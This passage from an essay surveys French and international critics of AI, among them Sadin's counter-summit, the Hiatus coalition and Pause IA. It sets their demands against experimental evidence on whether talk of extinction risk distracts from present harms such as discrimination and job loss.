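Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this assumption in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their analysis plans in advance. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its benefits or the harm it does now, such as discrimination and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*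 (2025), Hoes and Gilardi report that the catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were also much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

Experiments of this size can detect quite small effects. Suppose researchers compare two groups of 900 people on a five-point scale, and the answers have a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, of one point. The margin of error for the difference between the two averages is then:

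1.96 × √(1/900 + 1/900) ≈ 0.09 points

If the headlines had made people noticeably less worried about discrimination, the researchers would probably have seen it.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, cites the experiments to argue more broadly that people should generally assume one worry about AI doesn't displace another, though it accepts that this sometimes happens. But if the worries were complements, reading about extinction should have made people more concerned about present harms as well. The experiments show only that concern about present harms didn't fall.

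The experiments also leave out much of what critics mean by distraction. Participants read a few headlines and answered soon afterwards, whereas the public has heard about killer machines for years. Respondents can also say they are very worried about every danger on the list, but a minister with time to propose only one law has to choose. Gilardi told the University of Zurich's news service that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or", but an experiment on individuals can't show whether parliaments and newspapers follow that advice.

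The first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced systems, and 28 countries signed a declaration acknowledging them. More than a hundred organisations, including the British trade union federation, complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Critics who call warnings about these dangers a distraction had a point in this case, because a two-day meeting can include only so many subjects and guests.

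But workers didn't gain much when later summits paid less attention to extinction. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, Sadin complained that the preparations were mostly about the economy and left out education altogether. A year later, delegations from more than 80 countries met in New Delhi and produced a declaration with seven "chakras", or pillars. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French think tank that works on preventing major risks from AI, summed up the result in the title *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). Three summits can't settle the matter, since each had a different host with its own priorities, but they suggest that concerns about both discrimination and extinction have been losing space to the promise of investment.

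Talk of extinction may also hold the public's attention less than critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to take part in governing AI, argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, see no connection between extinction and their own lives, and underestimate exponential growth (something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years). Their evidence, including tests of different messages, indicates that people become more concerned when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, AI safety campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms, and talk of extinction is unlikely to distract the public from those harms.

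### The counter-summit in Paris

While heads of state and technology executives met at the Grand Palais for the Paris summit on 10 February 2025, Sadin held a "counter-summit" that afternoon at the nearby Théâtre de la Concorde. He organised it with the Syndicat national des journalistes (SNJ), a journalists' union. He didn't mention extinction when he announced the event in an article for Green Left.

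Its title was "For a humanism of our time", and its seven themes were the environment, education, public services, writing, information, images and the voice. Nineteen organisations of artists and authors supported it, including associations of literary translators, screenwriters, photographers and composers. In a joint statement, the Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices (2025) said they opposed the plundering of creative works and worsening conditions for workers.

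Sadin wanted people from many professions to describe what AI had done to their work. He planned to hear from teachers whose pupils used ChatGPT for homework, and about media groups that were preparing to replace subeditors. Literary translators would explain that publishers now sent them poor machine translations and paid them less to fix them. Makers of animated films would describe how new software was eliminating in months skills that took years to learn. He also promised a diagram of AI's environmental costs.

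He chose such witnesses because he thinks it naive to ask the engineers and entrepreneurs, who would be judging their own products. A translator knows better than an engineer what her publisher pays her. But organisers who invite people to describe damage will mostly hear about damage, so the testimony can't show how common it is. Translators also couldn't say much about whether a much more powerful system would obey its operators. That question requires asking engineers, preferably including some who have left the industry or would lose money by telling the truth.

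The counter-summit was also meant to start a movement. Sadin wanted each sector, in France and abroad, to write a charter of minimum demands without waiting for legislators, most of whom he considers dazzled by innovation and worn down by lobbyists. He said people had already asked him to support similar events in Mexico City, Berlin and Tokyo.

He doesn't object to every use of AI. In the same article he distinguishes software that helps make aircraft more fuel-efficient, where people remain in charge, from systems that tell people what to do and systems that produce text, images and sound. He thinks the last two kinds now dominate and are redefining humanity.

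Sadin therefore disagrees with some of his natural allies. Organisations that collect royalties for artists wanted AI companies to pay for the works they use. He considered the demand legitimate but flawed, because asking for payment implicitly accepts that machines should have creative abilities. But a novelist who needs the money may reasonably prefer taking a fee to refusing on principle, particularly if the companies are going to build the machine anyway.

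Eight months later, Sadin told Libération that the day had been intense and crowded, but admitted that it had then fallen flat like a soufflé. This is why *Le désert de nous-mêmes* ends with a practical guide of seven demands, which he treats as non-negotiable, and seven kinds of action. He wants people in many parts of society to stop being passive spectators of automation. If they don't, he says, they will become a mass of useless people because others will have decided their future.

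The reviewer in À contretemps has the impression that Sadin no longer really believes in his demands. The book gives some grounds for this, since it says that people almost never recover a faculty once they have begun to give it up. If that were strictly true, his demands would come too late for anyone who has already handed her writing to a chatbot, though they could still help a school that hasn't done so.

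Sadin's preferred remedy seems to be much stronger than regulation, which he calls a great illusion in a chapter title. In the introduction, he reproaches politicians and the public for not demanding an outright ban on generative AI as soon as ChatGPT appeared. An early outline of his book included a chapter in favour of "a Luddism of our time", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The Luddites objected to what machines that worked as intended did to their wages and trades. Sadin's objection is similar, and would remain if engineers removed every risk of an accident.

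### A coalition against the spread of AI

More than twenty French organisations, in a coalition called Hiatus, made a broader set of objections just before the same summit. Its first signatories included leaders or members of the human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the trade union federation Solidaires and the secondary teachers' union SNES-FSU. L'Atelier Paysan, which helps farmers build their own equipment, also took part.

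Hiatus' manifesto, *L’IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux* (2025), argues that AI does harm at every stage, from mining to office work. Making more chips and running more data centres requires raw materials, water and energy. The people who build and maintain the systems, especially in poorer countries, are exploited more harshly. Employers use the software to control staff and reduce the skill their jobs require, and public services use it to save money at the expense of people who need help. The signatories accept that some applications might serve the public, but demand "democratic control over this technology and a drastic limitation of its uses".

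They have no confidence in the AI Act, which they say exists mainly to promote a booming market. They also reject the argument that Europe must keep up with the United States and China. They argue that Europe is so far behind that it has probably already lost the race, so spending heavily on it with public money is both absurd and dangerous.

Stéphane Bortzmeyer, a French computer engineer who generally agrees with these organisations, argues in *Faut-il critiquer l'IA ?* (2025) that their appeal has the wrong target because it gives AI too large a role. For example, a benefits office that wants to cut spending can refuse claims with a spreadsheet or a strict manager, so a ban on AI would leave the claimants no better off. But software can make such a policy cheaper to apply to millions of people, so limiting the software may still protect some of them.

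### A pause or a prohibition

Pause IA starts from the possibility that AI will kill people on an enormous scale. Its page *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* lists how likely various scientists, executives and forecasters think such a disaster is. LeCun considers it less likely than an asteroid strike, while others expect it. Pause IA warns that readers can't compare the figures directly, because the people listed don't all define disaster the same way or have the same period in mind. It then argues that readers can oppose letting companies take the risk whatever their own estimate. This is reasonable for anyone who thinks the disaster has a meaningful probability, but a reader who agrees with LeCun would need another reason to join.

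The wider PauseAI movement wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had also published the pause letter of March 2023, organised a statement with a more open-ended demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. It mentions extinction, but also people losing their economic usefulness, civil liberties and control over events.

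More than a thousand people had signed when The Decoder reported on it. They included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed, as did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Benanti, the Vatican's adviser. Few of them have much in common with one another, let alone with the Extropians.

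Not all signers interpret the statement the same way. Russell described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. The difference is small for a company that can't meet the requirement, but it matters for the future. People who want safety measures hope engineers will eventually satisfy them, while people who want a ban may hope engineers never do.

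### Where the demands meet

| Who | What they want to stop or limit | What would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Sadin | Systems that take over people's judgement and creative abilities | No safety test would answer his objection |
| Hiatus | Most uses of AI | Democratic control that puts human, social and environmental rights first |
| Pause IA and the wider movement | Training the most powerful general systems | Knowledge of how to make them safe, and democratic control |
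| Signers of the October 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |

All of them want the public to have a say before companies change how people live, and none accepts that a race between countries makes the outcome inevitable. They disagree, however, about how to respond to the race. Stubbs writes that regulation is stalled because Americans fear that slowing down would let China take the lead. Hiatus's argument that the race is already lost may persuade a French minister, but it gives an American or Chinese official no reason to stop. Rey, who doubts that a society can safely abstain from a technology that gives others power, would challenge both Hiatus and Sadin.

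What each side demands depends partly on where the harm occurs. The French parliament can protect benefit claimants in Lille from an algorithm by forbidding their benefits office to use it, even if all other countries allow it. But it can't protect them from a superintelligence that a company builds in California or Shenzhen. People who fear extinction therefore need an international agreement, while Hiatus and the SNJ can achieve part of what they want in one country or even one newspaper.

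Limiting how AI is used also wouldn't necessarily limit its development. A laboratory could train a superintelligence without selling it to any school, employer or public office, and so respect most of Hiatus's demands while still taking the risk that Pause IA wants to prevent. A treaty banning superintelligence, in turn, would not remove existing chatbots from classrooms or raise translators' pay. The two groups would find it easiest to cooperate on data centres. Hiatus objects to the resources they consume, and developers need them to train the most powerful systems, so a strict limit on building them would give both groups part of what they want.

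Ownership divides the critics too. In *Faut-il arrêter l’IA… ou la socialiser ?*, a September editorial for the communist outlet *Nos Révolutions*, Pompougnac (2026) asks whether people should stop AI or socialise it, meaning put it under collective ownership. Public ownership could change who profits from a system and what it is used for, but it would not by itself give a laboratory the knowledge to control a superintelligence.

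The sociologist Dominique Boullier combines these positions. He supported a report by Pause IA and wants governments to ban "rogue" AI systems, but he refuses to join what he calls a chorus of prophets, who make the danger sound so vast that everyone feels powerless. He recommends taking on the companies while they are still young, fragile and arrogant. He also prefers to discuss particular AI systems, because some kinds give people a better hold on what the machine is doing.

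Sadin's complaint about prophets doesn't fit those who signed the October statement, because they asked governments to stop the leading AI companies from pursuing a goal the companies had announced. Their position is therefore hard to describe as Silicon Valley's ideology, by which he means a model that countries import and adapt to. The description fits executives much better when they say that superintelligence is dangerous, nobody can stop it, and their own company should therefore build it.

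Sadin could still find some of the Californian creed in the statement. It begins with the claim that innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and its first condition suggests that scientists might one day make superintelligence acceptable. By the logic he applied to royalties, anyone who asks for a safe superintelligence has already agreed to superintelligence. But the second condition, public support, answers much of this objection. If most citizens came to agree with Sadin that they should go on writing, judging and deciding for themselves, they could refuse to support a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe.
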